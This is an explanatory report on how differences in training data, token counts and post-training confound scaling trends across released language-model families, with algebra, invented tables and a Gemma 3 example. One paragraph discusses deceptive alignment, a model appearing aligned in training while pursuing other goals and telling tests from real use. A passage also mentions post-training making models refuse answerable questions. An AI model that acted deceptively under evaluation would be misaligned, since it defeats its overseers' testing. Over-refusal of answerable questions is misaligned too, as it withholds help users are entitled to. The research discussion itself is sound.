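# Confounded model families: when larger and smaller models differ in data, recipe and post-training

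## Model families, training recipes and trends that reverse

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece. Developers usually release these models in families, with several sizes under one name. Meta's Llama 3 family, for instance, includes models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Researchers who want to know how size affects a behaviour often use such a family because someone else has already paid to train it. They run the same test on every model, plot the scores against size and interpret the curve as the effect of making a model bigger.

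A trend across a model family shows the effect of size only if nothing else that affects the score differs between the models. In many families, the models also differ in how much text they were trained on, which text it was, and what post-training they received. This report uses "recipe" to mean everything in training other than the number of parameters. When scores rise smoothly with size, the recipe may account for some of the improvement. The problem is worse when the trend reverses, because a change of recipe at one size can cause a reversal on its own.

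### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve its predictions, mostly the strengths of the connections between the network's units. A model's size means its number of parameters, though researchers count them differently. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, while other researchers count everything. The choice matters mainly for very small models, where these tables can be a large share of the total. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text, so it has a total size and a smaller active size. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B is named for its 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones.

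Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues' training text contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. This ratio depends on the vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, against 3.17 for Llama 2, so the same English text takes about a fifth fewer tokens with Llama 3's vocabulary. A model's token count is the number of tokens its developer trains it on, including repeats of the same text.

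Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A simple approximation links it to the other two quantities:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Making a prediction at one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, or 6ND over the whole training run. The formula ignores a term that grows with the length of the passage, which is minor when the network is wide compared with the passage. For mixture-of-experts models, *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses the number of active parameters as N.

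OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to the 3.14 × 10²³ listed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Qwen3-8B, a recent small model, has 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which *ÜberWeb* converts to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. It used more than five times GPT-3's compute with less than a twentieth of the parameters, because it had 4,500 training tokens per parameter and GPT-3 had fewer than two. "Scale" can therefore mean parameters or compute, and ranking models by one can give a different order from ranking them by the other.

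### From pretraining to a released family

Developers train a model in stages. They first collect and filter text, then pretrain the network to predict the next token across the whole collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for leading models. The resulting base model encodes a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably do as a user asks. Given a question, it may well continue with a second question, since lists of questions are common in its training text.

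Post-training is all training after pretraining. It typically begins with instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the base model on instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People compare or rate the model's responses, and the developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then adjusts the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, rather than from larger models alone. If so, the recipe can affect scores more in recent families than in older ones.

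In distillation, the developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". This can happen at more than one stage of training. When the teacher is the largest model in a family and the students are the smaller ones, the smaller models have had a kind of training that the largest could not have had.

The developer finally publishes a set of models, which may include a base model, a post-trained one, or both at each size. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) defines a family as models from one provider that "typically share a number of features", such as pretraining method, but differ in others, such as size or instruction tuning. The grouping can be loose. Among the families in *OpenResearcher* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss has a 20-billion-parameter and a 120-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-V4 has a Pro and a Flash variant, and Qwen3 includes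 both dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and mixture-of-experts models. Members may also differ in the number of tokens they were trained on. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 12 trillion tokens for the 12-billion model in Google's Gemma 3 family and 14 trillion for the 27-billion one.

How much of this an outsider can check depends on how open the release is. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes closed-weight models, available only through the developer's interface, from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. Most families that researchers plot are open-weight, so parts of the recipe are not public. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld even the model's size. A few research suites, including Pythia and OLMo, are far more open.

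### Four shapes of scaling trend

A scaling trend is how a measured behaviour changes as models get larger or use more training compute. Four shapes are common. In standard scaling, performance improves with scale, and in inverse scaling it gets worse. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls and then rises, and in inverted-U scaling it rises and then falls. The last two contain a reversal, which is a change in the trend's direction at some scale.

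The accuracies below are invented. They are percentages on a two-choice test, where guessing scores 50.

| Shape | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 58 | 66 | 74 |
| Inverse | 50 | 42 | 34 | 26 |
| U-shaped | 50 | 42 | 34 | 61 |
| Inverted-U | 50 | 58 | 66 | 55 |

Someone who could test only the three smaller models could not distinguish the standard row from the inverted-U row, or the inverse row from the U-shaped one. Only the last column distinguishes the rows in each pair, and it contains the result of just one model per row.

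A model that guessed at random would score near 50. A score well below that, such as 34, means the model is picking the wrong answer with some consistency, so it has learned something, but not the right thing. Inverse scaling interests people partly because it can be a by-product of growing ability.

"Performance" here means whatever the researcher wants more of, so if a plot shows the share of answers that repeat a popular myth, a rising line is inverse scaling. "Larger" also needs a definition. In *Inverse Scaling*, a report on a public contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) call a model larger if it used more training compute, whether from more parameters or more data. This is reasonable because compute predicts general performance better than parameter count does, but it means that a model can count as larger just because it was trained on more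 tokens, which is a difference in recipe. McKenzie and colleagues warn that comparing families by compute can mislead, because families differ in their ratio of size to data.

### Forecasting large models from small ones

Training a large model is too expensive to do by trial and error, so developers experiment on small ones and extrapolate. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes the practice as ubiquitous. A developer might train each small model on a different mixture of web text, code and books, then train the large model on the mixture that worked best.

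The hope of predicting large models from small ones rests on how loss changes with scale. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls smoothly as a power law in parameters, data or compute, as long as the other two are not limiting. In their fit, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's final loss, and its pass rate on part of a set of programming problems, from runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. For the loss forecast, OpenAI trained the small models by the same methods as the large one. In a released family, the small and large models may have been trained by different methods.

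Scores on particular tasks follow scaling trends less regularly than loss does. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could change the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however, predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of less than 3 percentage points. The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the more successful forecasts came from fits that excluded any run scoring less than 5 points above chance. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it removes the range where much of an inverse or U-shaped curve lies. The forecasts also concern a developer's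 own runs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) interprets the wider literature similarly, concluding that accuracy often follows a simple law in compute under controlled training, but that mixed training pipelines frequently break it.

Small models are more sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried many random combinations of settings at each model size. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss; at 134 million, 28.1% did. With only 4 combinations per size they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. These models are far smaller than any in a typical released family, but the result illustrates how poor tuning of the small models,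 which is also a difference in recipe, can make the left-hand end of a curve too low.

Forecasts are especially important in arguments about AI risk because many of the models people worry about do not exist yet. If a fault gets steadily worse from 1 to 16 billion parameters, a pessimist would expect it to keep getting worse in larger models. An optimist could reply that scaling may be U-shaped, with the fault limited to models of middling ability and fixed by further scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) speculate about how this could happen, but did not test their explanation. They suggest that medium-sized models are good enough at an easier, misleading task to fall for it, while large models are good enough to ignore it and do the real task.

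In an inverted-U trend, behavior improves with size and then worsens, so a model family may behave well at every size anyone has tested and badly at the next. McKenzie and colleagues connect this to deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system appears to pursue the intended goal during training and pursues a different one elsewhere. A model with little grasp of its own situation cannot do that, so good results from small models would be weak evidence about a large one that can tell when people are testing it. In 2023 they wrote that nobody had yet observed deceptive alignment, probably in part because models of the time were bad at recognizing tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This makes straight-line forecasts from small models harder to defend, though it does not show that any trend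 has turned for the worse.

Both sides treat size as the cause, but the invented table shows how little evidence they may have for that. In the U-shaped row, the whole recovery from 34 to 61 depends on the score of one 64-billion-parameter model. If its developer trained it the same way as the three smaller models, size is the natural explanation, and an optimist has some reason to expect a still larger model to do well. But the developer may also have given it more tokens, cleaner data, or a round of RLHF that the others never had. In that case, the 16-billion model might have recovered too with the same treatment, and a larger model without it might not. The plotted points would be identical either way, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether size or the training recipe caused the bend.

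## What goes wrong when size and recipe change together

A little algebra shows how a difference in recipe gets into a curve that researchers read as the effect of size. Suppose a model's score y on some test follows

$$y = a + b\log N + c\log D + dR + e$$

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before. R is 1 if the developer gave the model some extra ingredient, such as a round of post-training, and 0 if not. Token count is also part of the recipe, but it has its own term because developers often publish it. R covers everything else. The constant a sets the general level, and e is random error unrelated to the other terms. Logarithms are to base 4, so b is the number of points that a fourfold increase in parameters adds when tokens and R stay the same. The coefficient c is the equivalent for tokens, and d is the number of points that the extra ingredient adds.

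Someone who plots y against log N and draws the best straight line through the points has left out D and R. The slope of that line is the covariance of log N with y (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of log N. Putting the equation for y into the covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log N, y) = b\,\mathrm{Var}(\log N) + c\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log N, \log D) + d\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log N, R) + \mathrm{Cov}(\log N, e)$$

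The constant a has dropped out because it never varies. The last term shrinks towards zero as the number of models grows, because the error has nothing to do with size. Dividing by the variance, the fitted slope tends to

$$b + c\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\log N, \log D)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log N)} + d\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\log N, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(\log N)}$$

Only b is the effect of adding parameters. Each fraction measures how fast an omitted quantity rises with log N. If every model has the same token count, the fraction for tokens is 0, and tokens don't bias the line's slope. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, the fraction is 1, and the line's slope includes all of c. If the smaller models had more tokens, the fraction is negative, and on a test where tokens help, size looks less useful than it is.

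The bias therefore arises only if the omitted quantity both affects the score and varies with size. There is good evidence that recipes affect scores. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 open base models and tried to predict their benchmark results. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, always guessing the median score gave an average error of 13.2 points. Using parameter and training token counts reduced the error to 4.4, and adding details of architecture and data reduced it to 3.7. Across all the benchmarks, the extra details cut the error by between 3 and 28%. Liu and colleagues stress that their evidence is observational, since existing models differ in many design decisions at once, though a few small training runs of their own largely confirmed their findings about code and web text.

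### One run per size

Adding log D and R to the regression would remove the bias if the regression could separate the terms. A released family usually has one training run per size, and that is often too little. Take a family with k tokens per parameter at every size, so that log D = log k + log N. The equation becomes

$$y = (a + c\log k) + (b + c)\log N + dR + e$$

and the scores determine only the sum b + c. With b = −5 and c = 8, the line has the same slope as with b = 3 and c = 0, and the constant can absorb the rest of the difference. Adding parameters without tokens would do harm if b is −5 and help if b is 3. No number of further models at the same ratio would show which is right.

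A recipe change at a single size is just as bad. If R is 1 for the largest model only, d can take whatever value makes the equation pass through that model's score. The regression then estimates the effect of size entirely from the other models, even though the largest model is the one that bends the curve. Even when the ratio of tokens to parameters varies, four models are just enough to determine four coefficients. The equation then fits every point perfectly, leaving no data to check it against.

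Statisticians call this collinearity, and it causes problems well before the variables are perfectly correlated. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* (Johnston, Jones and Manley, 2017) gives an example from British elections. On its own, household deprivation in a constituency had a positive coefficient (0.23) for the vote share of the party UKIP. Adding educational qualifications to the regression changed the coefficient to −0.41, even though deprivation and qualifications each accounted for only 49% of the variation in the other. In a model family with a constant ratio of tokens (D) to parameters (N), log N accounts for 100% of the variation in log D.

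The standard formula for loss has the same weakness:

$$L(N,D) = AN^{-\alpha} + BD^{-\beta} + E$$

The first two terms are the loss due to limited size and limited data, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. If D = kN, the data term becomes Bk^(−β)N^(−β), which has nearly the same shape as the size term. If the exponents were equal, the runs would determine only the combination A + Bk^(−α). In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) prove that the instability of the separate estimates grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents.

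Kricheli and colleagues trained models of 5 to 77 million parameters in two layouts. One used 12 fixed ratios, between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid that crossed 10 sizes with 12 amounts of data. Fits to the grid predicted held-out losses better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. On training runs that other groups had released, grids predicted better only about half the time at the paper's usual threshold, so it is unclear how much the layout matters in practice once a study has several ratios. With only one ratio, the problem is algebraic, so larger models do not fix it. Kricheli and colleagues suggest splitting the runs between two widely separated ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

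A regression can also run without trouble and still be inconclusive. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) regressed a measure of how much models can recall from a prompt on both size and recipe. The size coefficient was clearly positive. The recipe coefficient was 0.123, with a confidence interval from −0.521 to 0.363, which is compatible with no effect or a sizeable one in either direction. Only three of the 11 models had a modern recipe, and the paper calls the null result weak.

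### False and hidden reversals

A recipe difference can tilt a curve or bend it, depending on how the difference is spread over the sizes. Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, would score 50, 45, 40 and 35 with equal token counts. If each model instead gets four times the tokens of the next smaller one, and each fourfold increase adds 8 points, the scores become 50, 53, 56 and 59. The trend now rises instead of falling, but it is still a straight line because the token effect grows by the same amount at each step. A recipe change at one size adds its whole effect in a single step. If that effect is larger than the usual change between sizes and has the opposite sign, the curve reverses direction there.

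The table works through two invented cases. All scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Case | 1 billion parameters | 4 billion | 16 billion | 64 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False U: same recipe at every size | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| False U: post-training adds 20 at the largest size | 50 | 45 | 40 | 55 |
| Hidden reversal: same recipe at every size | 50 | 40 | 30 | 45 |
| Hidden reversal: the largest model's recipe costs 20 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 25 |

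In the false U example, accuracy falls by 5 points with every fourfold increase in size, but the developer gives only the largest model a round of post-training, so a plot of the released family shows U-shaped scaling. Any post-training benefit over 5 points would have produced the U. The formula also gives the error in a straight-line fit. The fraction for R is 0.3 here, so the 20-point benefit raises the fitted slope by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, from a true value of −5 to +1. Johnston and colleagues call a change of sign like this "reverse interpretation".

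A fifth model with 256 billion parameters and the same post-training would score 30 + 20 = 50, down from 55, so the fall would resume. In a real U-shaped trend, the score would be more likely to keep rising. A fifth model would therefore help distinguish the two cases, but the suspect model is often the largest in the family, which leaves no larger model to compare it with.

The opposite mistake is to miss a real reversal. With the same recipe, performance would recover from 30 to 45 at 64 billion parameters, but something in the largest model's recipe lowers its score by 20 points, to 25. It might be a poorer data mixture, or post-training that makes the model refuse questions it could answer. The published scores then fall with each increase in size, and a reader would mistake the pattern for plain inverse scaling.

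For safety research, the worrying version has the signs reversed. Suppose good behaviour would score 50, 60, 70 and 55 as size increases under one recipe, an inverted U, but extra post-training raises the last score to 75. The released 64-billion-parameter model does behave well, but the family's scores of 50, 60, 70 and 75 hide the fact that greater size has started to make behaviour worse. The next larger model may need more correction than its developer expects.

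Recipe differences can also hide an effect of size. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic relationship between size and endorsement within the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral families. The paper concludes that the biases it measured probably come from training data or alignment procedures that persist across sizes. That may be right, but a flat trend shows only that the effects of size and recipe add up to roughly zero. Size could still have a substantial effect if recipe differences offset it. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but comparing released models could not rule it out.

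### Four things "the effect of scale" can mean

So far the effect of size has meant b, the effect of more parameters with everything else fixed, but researchers often want to know a different effect. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* recounts a similar argument about obesity. Hernán and Taubman held that "the effect of obesity" on mortality has no definite meaning until someone specifies how people would lose the weight, because exercise and liposuction may have different effects. The paper objects that on this view states such as high blood pressure could no longer count as causes, although epidemiology has done well by treating them as causes. The demand for a specific intervention is easier to accept for language models, because a developer with enough money can enlarge a model in several specific ways and measure the result of each.

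The next table continues the invented example. Quadrupling the parameters lowers the score by 5 points, quadrupling the tokens raises it by 8, and post-training raises it by 20. The larger released model has four times the parameters and twice the tokens of the smaller one, and only the larger one had post-training.

| Question | Comparison that answers it | Answer here |
|---|---|---|
| What do more parameters do at a fixed token count? | Several sizes, same tokens, same recipe | −5 |
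| What do more parameters do at fixed tokens per parameter? | Several sizes at one ratio, same recipe | −5 + 8 = +3 |
| What does more compute do if the developer spends it optimally? | Several sizes at each compute budget, then the best model from each budget | +3 for 16 times the compute |
| What happens if a user chooses the larger released model? | The released models as they are | −5 + 4 + 20 = +19 |

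All four answers are correct, and they range from −5 to +19.

The fixed-token comparison isolates b, and Pythia's developers designed their suite around it. But tokens per parameter fall as models grow, so the largest model may be undertrained for its size. Cerebras-GPT, a family from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, avoids this by training every model on 20 tokens per parameter. However, comparing its scores across sizes gives only the sum b + c.

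For optimal compute, the best-known answer comes from the Chinchilla study. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. Since compute is roughly 6ND, 16 times the compute then allows four times as many of each, and the answer matches the fixed-ratio one. This match depends on the best ratio staying constant as compute grows, and estimates of how the ratio changes can be unreliable. Kricheli and colleagues compared two layouts on the same Wikipedia text. One implied that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.36, and the other implied 0.68. With the invented numbers, the effect of 16 times the compute would then be +6.6 or −1.7 points, so even the sign is in doubt. Neither exponent is very reliable, because the models were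 tiny and one of the fits had hit a limit set by the researchers. "Optimal" here also means lowest loss, and the allocation that achieves it may not be the best one for a particular behaviour.

Using the same training settings throughout does not show the optimal use of compute either. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares models of 14 and 92 million parameters that made 20 passes over datasets of different sizes, and labels the results "fixed-recipe scaling" to distinguish them from compute-optimal curves. In tests of other settings on small datasets, longer training and stronger regularisation (measures that discourage a model from memorising its training text) usually did better. A fixed recipe can suit one end of the range better than the other, and part of the curve then reflects how well the recipe suits each scale.

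### What a scaled model family still lets vary

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) defines a "scaled model family" as a set of models that differ only in number of parameters and number of training tokens. This requirement is much stricter than sharing a brand name. In the regression, R is the same for every member of such a family, so dR becomes part of the constant. A scaled family can be used to answer the fixed-token or the fixed-ratio question if it contains models with the right combinations of parameters and training tokens.

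Models in a scaled family can differ in more than parameter count. Token counts can differ, so a family with one run per size may still confound tokens with parameters. Random seeds can differ too. Developers also usually add parameters by making the network wider and deeper and giving it more attention heads, the components that relate each token to the others. In the families that Choshen and colleagues collected, these features change in step with parameter count, so comparing models within those families can't separate depth from size.

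Checkpoints introduce a less obvious difference in recipe. Choshen and colleagues count every checkpoint as a separate model, so they treat one saved after 100 billion tokens of a longer run like a model whose whole run was 100 billion tokens. However, developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the checkpoint has not been through that last phase. They accept that the two generally differ, but found that including checkpoints made their forecasts of loss considerably more accurate. That is a good reason to use checkpoints for forecasting, but a weaker reason to use them for estimating c, because part of the apparent effect of tokens may come from the learning rate.

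Studies of released models often treat models that share a brand name as if they differed only in size. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat an action they have just seen fail. It found a milder effect in the larger model of a family, and it bases its claim about scale on this comparison because training data within a family is "held roughly fixed". *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests how well small models define rare words after heavy compression, and found less damage in the larger member of five families out of six. It does not claim that only size differed, because the released files don't show the training data or compute used for each size. This position is safer because a comparison within a family controls for what all the models share, but not for the other ways in which the larger and smaller models differ.

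Statistical adjustment for family has the same limit. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives each family its own intercept and slope, but acknowledges that this only partly controls for the compute and architecture that change with size. Better reporting would help. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that most omit details needed to reproduce the fits.

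A shared origin can also make models look too similar. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies models that give in when a user pushes back. Its three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, come from a common parent, and the paper warns that the differences between them are probably smaller than they would be between independently trained models.

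### Interaction, noise and mediation

Confounding occurs when models of different sizes receive different recipes, while interaction occurs when the same recipe has different effects at different sizes. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls the two "entirely different", and either can occur alone. Suppose a developer releases every size both with and without post-training. In order of increasing size, the base models score 50, 45, 40 and 35, and post-training adds 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, so the post-trained models all score 55. Neither series is confounded, but scores fall with size in the base models and stay flat in the post-trained ones. Size therefore has no single effect, and a researcher has to state the recipe along with the result.

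*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) found that the gap in uncertainty between base models and professional writers hardly changed with size in the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 families. Post-training widened the gap, but by less in larger models. This looks like an interaction between size and post-training, although some confounding may remain if the developers used different post-training for different sizes. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), by contrast, the effects of size and recipe seem to be additive. Factual recall rose with the logarithm of size in 16 models from four families. Llama was above the common trend and Gemma and Qwen were below it, and the paper reports that the families differed in level but not in slope.

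Noise can also distort a curve. Choshen and colleagues report that changing a model's random starting weights can shift its loss by up to 4%. In studies they reviewed, doubling the tokens lowered the loss of 400-million-parameter models by about the same amount, and removing duplicate text lowered Pythia's by about 5%. A single run cannot reliably distinguish changes of that size from luck. Retraining with new seeds would average out the noise but not the effect of a recipe difference. Adding test questions reduces only the error in measuring each model. Extrapolation amplifies the effect of noise. In *Feedback That Backfires*, a straight-line fit implied that the effect would vanish at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moved that point to values between 20 and 79 billion.

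Mediation is harder to separate from confounding because both can produce identical numbers. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) defines a confounder as a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, and a mediator as a step on the path from one to the other. A large budget that pays for both a bigger network and cleaner data is a confounder by this definition. But a developer may also choose the recipe because of the model's size. It may distil a small model because a larger teacher is available, or train the largest model on fewer tokens because each token takes more compute to process. Size then affects the score directly, through b, and indirectly, through the developer's choice of recipe.

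The extra terms in the slope formula are a bias if the goal is to estimate b, but they are the indirect part of the answer if the goal is to estimate the total effect of a developer's choice of size. Schuler and colleagues point out that researchers generally cannot tell from statistical analysis which role a variable plays, so they have to decide from what they know of the case. Here, they need to know why the developer changed the recipe.

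### Recipe changes as part of scaling

One objection is that recipe changes are part of scaling as developers practise it. Developers don't train their largest model with settings and data chosen for their smallest, and doing so would probably produce a worse model. On this view, a released family is better evidence of what happens as models grow than a controlled comparison, which uses models that nobody would build in practice. Uncontrolled data can also produce good forecasts. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled about 100 public models from families with very different recipes and could still predict some results of larger models from smaller ones.

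The objection holds for anyone choosing between released models. It has some force for anyone forecasting the same developer's next release, as long as the developer's habits stay the same, which they may not. "The larger model" can also mean different treatments in different families. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* makes a similar point about breastfeeding, where "starting" may lead to weeks or months of breastfeeding, exclusive or supplemented, with different effects on a baby's weight. A result for one version may not carry over to another, so a curve from a family whose largest model got special post-training is poor evidence about a family whose largest model did not.

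The objection fails for the fixed-token and fixed-ratio questions, and the difference affects what people should do. In the false U, a user choosing between the released models should take the 64-billion-parameter model, which scores 55 against the 16-billion model's 40. But a developer who concluded from the same curve that size had fixed the fault might spend heavily on a still larger model, when giving the 16-billion model the same post-training would have raised its score to 60.

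## How pretraining differs between sizes in released families

Meta's first LLaMA family, released in 2023, had four sizes. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, trained the two smaller models on 1.0 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, and halved the learning rate for the larger pair. They published these differences, so readers can account for them when comparing sizes. In later families, pretraining often differs more between sizes, and developers have tended to publish less about how.

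The table shows what developers did at each size. Tokens are in trillions (T) and parameters in billions (B) unless marked otherwise. Ratios use exact parameter counts where the developer gives them and nominal sizes elsewhere. The exact counts include embeddings but not image or audio encoders. For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, active parameters and the ratios based on them are in brackets.

| Family | Sizes | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Distilled in pretraining | Type |
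|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 (2023) | 6.7B / 13.0B / 32.5B / 65.2B | 1.0T / 1.0T / 1.4T / 1.4T | 149 / 77 / 43 / 21 | No | Dense |
| Falcon (2023), largest model | 180B | over 3.5T | over 19 | No | Dense |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | 2.6B / 9.2B / 27.2B | 2T / 8T / 13T | 765 / 866 / 477 | Two smaller sizes only | Dense |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 3 (2024) | 1B / 8B | 9T / over 15T | about 9,000 / over 1,800 | 1B only | Dense |
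| Gemma 3 (2025) | 1.0B / 3.9B / 11.8B / 27.0B | 2T / 4T / 12T / 14T | 2,000 / 1,030 / 1,019 / 518 | All sizes | Dense |
| Llama 4 (2025), Scout and Maverick | 109B (17B) / 400B (17B) | about 40T / about 22T | 367 (2,350) / 55 (1,290) | Details undisclosed | MoE |
| Qwen3 dense (2025) | 0.6B / 1.7B / 4B / 8B / 14B / 32B | 36T each | 60,000 / 21,000 / 9,000 / 4,500 / 2,600 / 1,100 | None reported | Dense |
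| Qwen3 MoE (2025) | 30B (3B) / 235B (22B) | 36T each | 1,200 (12,000) / 153 (1,640) | None reported | MoE |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | 5B / 8B / 12B / 26B (3.8B) / 31B | Not stated | Unknown | Not stated | Four dense, one MoE |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026), Flash and Pro | 284B (13B) / 1.6T (49B) | – | – | – | MoE |
| Qwen3.5 (2026), four of eight | 27B / 35B (3B) / 122B (10B) / 397B (17B) | – | – | – | Mixed |

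The last two rows list sizes only. Most of the other figures come from the developers' own reports, including *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023). Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduce Meta's figures for Llama 4. The token counts in the Llama 3 row come second-hand from *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) for the 1B model and *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) for the 8B model.

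Gemma 2's 9B model has the most tokens per parameter in its family only if embedding parameters are counted. Without them, the 2B model ranks first with 988 tokens per parameter, compared with 961 for the 9B model and 499 for the 27B model.

Most released families don't disclose the data mixture used for each size. Ul Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the pretraining documentation of 41 releases from 17 families against 24 criteria. Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 met the criterion for data size, but none met the one for composition by domain. When one report covered several sizes, they counted a criterion as met if any of those sizes met it, so the documentation of each size may be even less complete. Newer releases are not reliably better documented. Llama 1 met 10 of the 24 criteria, Llama 2 met 6 and Llama 3.1 met 8, while Gemma 3 met 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash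 met 3.

### Gemma 3, worked through

As the previous section showed, a token count that grows in proportion to model size changes the slope of a curve. Real token counts grow less regularly, which can also bend the curve. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives training token counts of 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion for the four models, from smallest to largest. The count doubles at the first step, triples at the second and rises by only a sixth at the third.

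Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that every fourfold increase in parameters lowers the score by 5 points and every fourfold increase in tokens raises it by 8. From 1B to 4B, the extra parameters subtract 4.9 points and the extra tokens add 4.0. From 4B to 12B the two effects are −4.0 and +6.3, and from 12B to 27B they are −3.0 and +0.9. If the 1B model scores 50, the others score 49.1, 51.4 and 49.3. The curve falls, rises and falls again, although both effects are constant and adding parameters alone always lowers the score. Under these assumptions, Google's actual token schedule produces both reversals without any change in the data or an added round of post-training.

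Researchers can still use two comparisons within the family. The 12B and 27B models come close to a fixed-token comparison, since the larger has 2.3 times the parameters but was trained on only 17% more tokens. The 4B and 12B models come close to a fixed-ratio comparison, with 1,030 and 1,019 training tokens per parameter. A single line through all three models would mix the effect of size at a fixed token count with its effect at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

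The 1B model fits neither comparison because it has about twice as many tokens per parameter as the next two sizes, a maximum input of 32,000 tokens where the others have 128,000, and no image encoder. The Gemma Team measured memorisation, meaning how often a model reproduces its training text, and found that the 1B model memorised less than the others, while the 4B, 12B and 27B models differed only marginally. The small difference between 12B and 27B is fair evidence that extra parameters had little effect on memorisation in that range. The rise from 1B to 4B could come from the extra parameters, from training on twice as many tokens, or from the other changes.

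Even the better pairs may be confounded. The Gemma Team distilled every size, but distillation may not help them all equally. Most published comparisons also use the post-trained versions, and post-training may differ between sizes.

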